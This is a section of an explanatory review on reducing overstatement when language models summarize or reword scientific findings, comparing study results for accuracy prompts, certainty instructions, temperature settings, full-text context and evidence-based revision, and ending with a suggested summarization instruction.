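Two models can also agree with each other more than either agrees with people. Jeong's two judges agreed with each other at 0.755 on whether a citation failed to support its claim, well above their agreement with the human checkers. The checkers weren't experts, so the models may have been right in some of these cases. But models learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes, so a second judge isn't a substitute for an expert.

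Before relying on one of these tools, a user can test how well it catches overstatement with the method James and colleagues used for their example. The user takes 50 sentences known to match their sources and makes a copy of each with one condition or hedge removed. The share of altered sentences the tool flags shows how much overstatement it catches, and the share of originals it flags shows how many false alarms to expect.

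## Instructions, settings and full texts that reduce overstatement

Automatic checks catch some overstatement after a model has written it. Researchers have also tried to prevent overstatement without retraining, by changing the instructions, settings or documents they give the models. Some of these changes helped, but one of the most obvious instructions made summaries broader.

### Asking for accuracy

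Peters and Chin-Yee compared three prompts. One only asked for a summary. Another included the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had produced the most accurate answers in an earlier study of prompts. The third told the model "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing".

The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference overall. The accuracy prompt multiplied the odds of a generalized conclusion (one that is generic, in the present tense or phrased as advice) by 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had such a conclusion themselves, and the table shows how many of their summaries did.

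| Model | Plain prompt | Step by step | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

The effect varied widely around the average. DeepSeek's count nearly doubled, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose by only six. Claude's fell by seven, which could easily be chance in one set of 100 summaries. All six models are old, so the accuracy prompt may affect current ones differently.

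Peters and Chin-Yee suggest the prompt may have worked like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, which tends to make them think of one. They haven't tested this, and they warn against treating models like people.

The prompt may also be too vague. A model can change "lowered" to "lowers" without writing anything plainly false, so a summary can arguably follow the instruction and still count as generalized. That would explain why the prompt didn't help, but not why five models did worse. Another guess is that the prompt led to longer summaries, which had more chances to include a broad claim, and one such claim was enough for a summary to count as generalized.

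A user who wants a faithful summary does better to name what it has to keep, such as the patients, the comparison and the hedges, than to rely on a general request for accuracy.

### Asking for the same certainty

Belem and colleagues tested an instruction that names one such property. They added three sentences, one at a time, to their prompts for rewording scientific findings. These instructed the model to keep the meaning of the source, not to make anything up, and to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text".

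With all three in place, the share of paraphrases that differed from their source in certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, averaged across the models. In news-style rewrites it fell from 64.3% to 41.9%.

The share of paraphrases that sounded surer than the source was 26.7% with no added instructions, 25.8% with the first sentence of instructions, 24.6% with the first two and 19.4% with all three. Most of the improvement came with the last sentence, which suggests that mentioning certainty explicitly helps. But the researchers never tested that sentence alone, so it's unclear whether the other two are necessary.

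With the last sentence added to the prompt, increases in certainty no longer clearly outnumbered decreases. But about 40% of the rewordings still differed in certainty from their source, though some of these differences are probably the model judge's mistakes. Belem and colleagues point out that the prompt mostly rebalanced the errors instead of preventing them. Understating other findings does not help a patient who reads an overstated one.

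The original prompts may have caused some of the trouble. The prompt for paraphrasing science included a rule against copying phrases from the text, so a model that followed it closely had to replace "may be" with something else. The prompt for paraphrasing X-ray sentences had no such rule, and the models changed certainty less often there.

Belem and colleagues suggest another reason for this gap. Models may have seen similar scientific claims in training and fall back on familiar wording, but they have no prior information about a particular patient's X-ray. The two kinds of text also differ in other ways, so the ban on copying may not matter much. Still, letting a model copy hedges word for word has little downside, even when the rest of the summary has to be in new words.

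The most careful prompt, used for simplifying X-ray sentences, included instructions to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations. Four of the five models changed certainty less often with this prompt than when they paraphrased X-ray sentences. The tasks differed, so this is only weak evidence that the extra instructions helped.

Word limits can also increase overstatement, since hedges take up space. Shorter outputs were more likely to sound surer than their source, even after the researchers adjusted for the model, the task and how closely the meaning matched. But several models still raised certainty in about 45 to 55% of news-style rewrites that were within one word of the source's length. A writer should leave room for the conditions but not expect extra space to solve the problem.

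### Two studies that disagree about temperature

A model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and then picking one. Temperature, T, controls how strongly the pick favors likely tokens:

- chance of picking a token is proportional to (its original probability)^(1/T)

Suppose a model's next word can only be "is", with a probability of 60%, or "may", with 40%. At a temperature of 1, the model picks "may" 40% of the time, and at 0.7, 36% of the time. At 0, it always picks the more likely word, which is called greedy decoding, so "may" never appears. If the probabilities were reversed, greedy decoding would pick "may" every time.

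The two studies that tested temperature reached opposite results.

| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperatures | 0 against 0.7 | 0 against 1, where the model picked only from the likeliest tokens, which together had 90% of the probability |
| Task | Summarizing abstracts | Rewording single scientific sentences |
| Models | Result not broken down by model | Several, with the largest effect in Llama 3.3 70B |
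| Measure | Generalized conclusions | Any change in certainty |
| Result at 0 | 76% lower odds | 9 to 20% more distortion, mostly toward greater certainty |

The 76% is a reduction in odds, though Peters and Chin-Yee describe it as "76% less likely". If half the summaries at temperature 0.7 had a generalized conclusion, 76% lower odds would mean that about 19% did at temperature 0. The estimate is also imprecise. It depends on 400 summaries at temperature 0, and the standard error in the paper implies that the true reduction could be from about 50% to 88%.

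Both results could be right, because the studies measured different things. A summary can keep the past tense and still lose a "may". Most medical abstracts have restricted conclusions, so when a model summarizes one, its most likely wording may follow the abstract's past tense. When a model rewords a hedged sentence, its most likely wording may be a plain statement. Greedy decoding would then reduce overstatement in the first task and increase it in the second. To test this, researchers would need to run the same models on the same texts at several temperatures and score the results on both measures.

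Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0 for high-stakes summaries. The other study gives developers good reason to test this setting on their own texts first, counting dropped hedges as well as broadened claims. Many chatbot websites don't let users change the temperature.

### Full documents with specific instructions

The largest improvement came from combining full texts with detailed instructions. Singha Roy and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents that each had cited in its own web-search reports, and turned web search off. They also wrote instructions that told the models to:

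- state the conditions in which a result was shown and not generalize beyond them
- point out disagreements between sources instead of silently choosing a side
- not combine separate findings into a stronger conclusion than the sources establish
- avoid conclusive language unless the sources clearly justify it
- admit when the sources don't support a conclusion

They tested the documents and the instructions separately and together on 61 research questions. The table shows the share of main conclusions that scored 3 or more on SmoothScore, meaning the conclusion needed a material change to match the evidence.

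| What the model was given | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | 29.4% | 60.9% |
| Web search and instructions | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| Full documents | 23.4% | 50.7% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12.1% | 25.1% |

For both models, combining instructions with documents lowered the rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. Luna's rate fell by about 4 points with instructions and 6 with documents, but by 17 with both. This makes sense because a model can't report a condition it hasn't read, and it may leave out one it has read unless it is instructed to include it.

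One question was how an AI system can learn new tasks without losing what it already knows. The web-search report recommended that old knowledge be softly protected, "not permanently frozen". The judge gave this a 4 because the cited documents showed that freezing parts of a model can work too. The report written with full documents and instructions also recommended protecting old knowledge, but it listed freezing among the possible methods and scored 1.

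Another question was whether models could process video and audio as efficiently as text. Luna's web-search report presented one design as the more promising and scored 4. When given the documents, Luna wrote that models "may" need a similar redesign, and the report scored 3. When also given the instructions, it added that the documents don't establish whether a key part of the design can stay small enough, and the score fell to 1. Stating the open question seems to have helped more than adding "may".

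The instructions didn't always help. When Luna compared two papers on training models to reason, it did best with the documents alone. It reported that one method had scored higher but that the tests in the two papers were run differently. With the instructions added, Luna called one paper "more explanatory" in its closest matching conclusion, and the score rose from 1 to 3. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often each kind of change occurred.

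The scoring also somewhat favors these instructions, because they warn against the faults the judge checks for, and the judge doesn't penalize conclusions that are weaker than the evidence supports. Both models gave about a tenth fewer main conclusions with documents and instructions than with web search alone, although their reports were 30 to 40% longer. Singha Roy and colleagues reasonably conclude that the reports hadn't become emptier, but they didn't measure whether some conclusions had become too cautious.

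For a single paper, a user can attach the whole article instead of a link and list what the summary must keep. A developer of a research agent could have it draft a report, fetch every document it cited, and then rewrite the report with those documents and the instructions. This won't fix a one-sided search, because the agent still gets only the documents it chose the first time.

### Revising a draft with extracted evidence

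The full documents that Luna cited came to about 117,000 tokens per report, and Sonnet's to about 324,000. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore also tested a shorter alternative, the evidence that SmoothScore had extracted for and against each conclusion, which came to about 11,000 tokens for Luna and 65,000 for Sonnet.

They had both models revise their web-search reports without searching again, and GPT-5 scored the results against expert-written criteria for a good report.

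| Material for the revision | Luna (draft scored 68.3) | Sonnet 5 (draft scored 64.4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing new | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| Full cited documents | +4.1 | +9.7 |
| Extracted evidence | +4.4 | +12.0 |

Asking a model to improve its draft without new material to check it against produced gains small enough to be chance. Those revisions were still 50 to 60% longer than the drafts, so extra length alone doesn't explain the gains in the other two rows.

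These scores measure the quality of the report, not overstatement, so a revised report could have gained points by covering more of the topics the experts wanted. The extracted evidence probably also reduces overstatement, since half of the extraction step is a search for limits and contrary results, but the researchers didn't test that.

A user could try a simple version by asking the model to list every condition, null result and contrary finding in the sources, then revise the draft using the list. This saves work only during the revision, because the model still has to read all the documents to make the list.

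### Adding related papers

Extra text doesn't help a model much unless it supplies what was missing. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 200 completed clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The models worked first from the trials' registry records alone, then from the records plus ten related abstracts. A search program chose abstracts similar to the trial, favoring those that a knowledge graph (a database of links between papers, drugs and diseases) connected to the trial's drug or disease.

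A small language model then estimated, from 0 to 1, how strongly the registry record supported each sentence of a summary. The average rose by 0.0125. This increase was statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but a very small effect can reach significance across 1,800 pairs of summaries. The three models had averaged between 0.160 and 0.251 before the change, so most sentences still had weak support afterwards.

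The measure is also a poor indicator of overstatement. One annotator rated 51 of the summaries written without the extra abstracts for six problems. Claims that went beyond the trial data scored worst, averaging 1.55 on a scale from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (faithful). The automatic scores barely correlated with these ratings (−0.058). No one rated the summaries written with the extra abstracts, so the retrieval system might not have reduced overstated claims at all.

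These claims appeared even though Williams had set the temperature to 0 and told the models to use only the trial record. The requests may have contributed, because a summary for doctors should cover side effects, but the seven fields the models received had no separate entry for them. Anyone who asks for a particular detail should check that the source contains it, or tell the model to point out when it's missing.

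### Requiring the past tense

Peters and Chin-Yee propose that developers automatically add a hidden instruction to users' requests, telling the model to report study results in the past tense. Leading medical journals already prefer this style. No one has tested the proposal on models.

Requiring summaries to be in the past tense would almost certainly lower the rates that Peters and Chin-Yee measured, since those mostly reflect changes of tense, but a past-tense summary can still leave out the comparison or the period. The rule is a sensible default for a summary of one study and takes almost no effort to apply, though it would suit a summary of many trials less well.

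### An instruction to try

The following instruction combines the parts that seem to have worked. No one has tested it in this form.

> Summarize the attached text, using only what it contains. For each main finding, state whom or what the researchers studied, what they compared, what they measured and for how long, if the text gives these details. Keep each claim as certain as it is in the text, copying hedges such as "may" and "suggests" and adding none. Don't turn an association into a cause. Give advice only if the text does, and no more strongly. Include results that limit or contradict the main finding. If the sources disagree, explain how. If they don't support a conclusion, say so.

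The lines about conditions, disagreement and unsupported conclusions are close to ones that Singha Roy and colleagues tested, and the line about certainty follows Belem and colleagues. The lines about causes, advice and copying hedges target documented errors, but there is no direct evidence that these lines prevent them. The whole instruction will probably work much better with the full text attached, since Luna improved only slightly when given instructions without documents.

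The ban on adding hedges exists because a model can also be too cautious. Even with all three of Belem and colleagues' instructions, about a fifth of the paraphrases sounded less certain than their source. In one case, researchers wrote that higher crop yields were "shown to be more effective" at reducing land use when combined with other measures, and a model changed this to "the results suggest".

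Too much caution can be dangerous when the finding is a warning. In another of their source sentences, 4.7% of patients stopped taking the blood thinner otamixaban because of bleeding, compared with 1.7% of patients on the alternative treatment. If a summary said only that otamixaban "may" cause more bleeding, a doctor could mistake a measured difference for a theoretical risk. And if every sentence has a "may", readers can't tell which findings are in doubt.

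The newer models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested rarely narrowed a conclusion, but none of the prompts asked for caution. A prompt that does could lead to more of these errors. Anyone who tests the instruction above should therefore include some firmly stated findings and count each one that the model weakens as an error.
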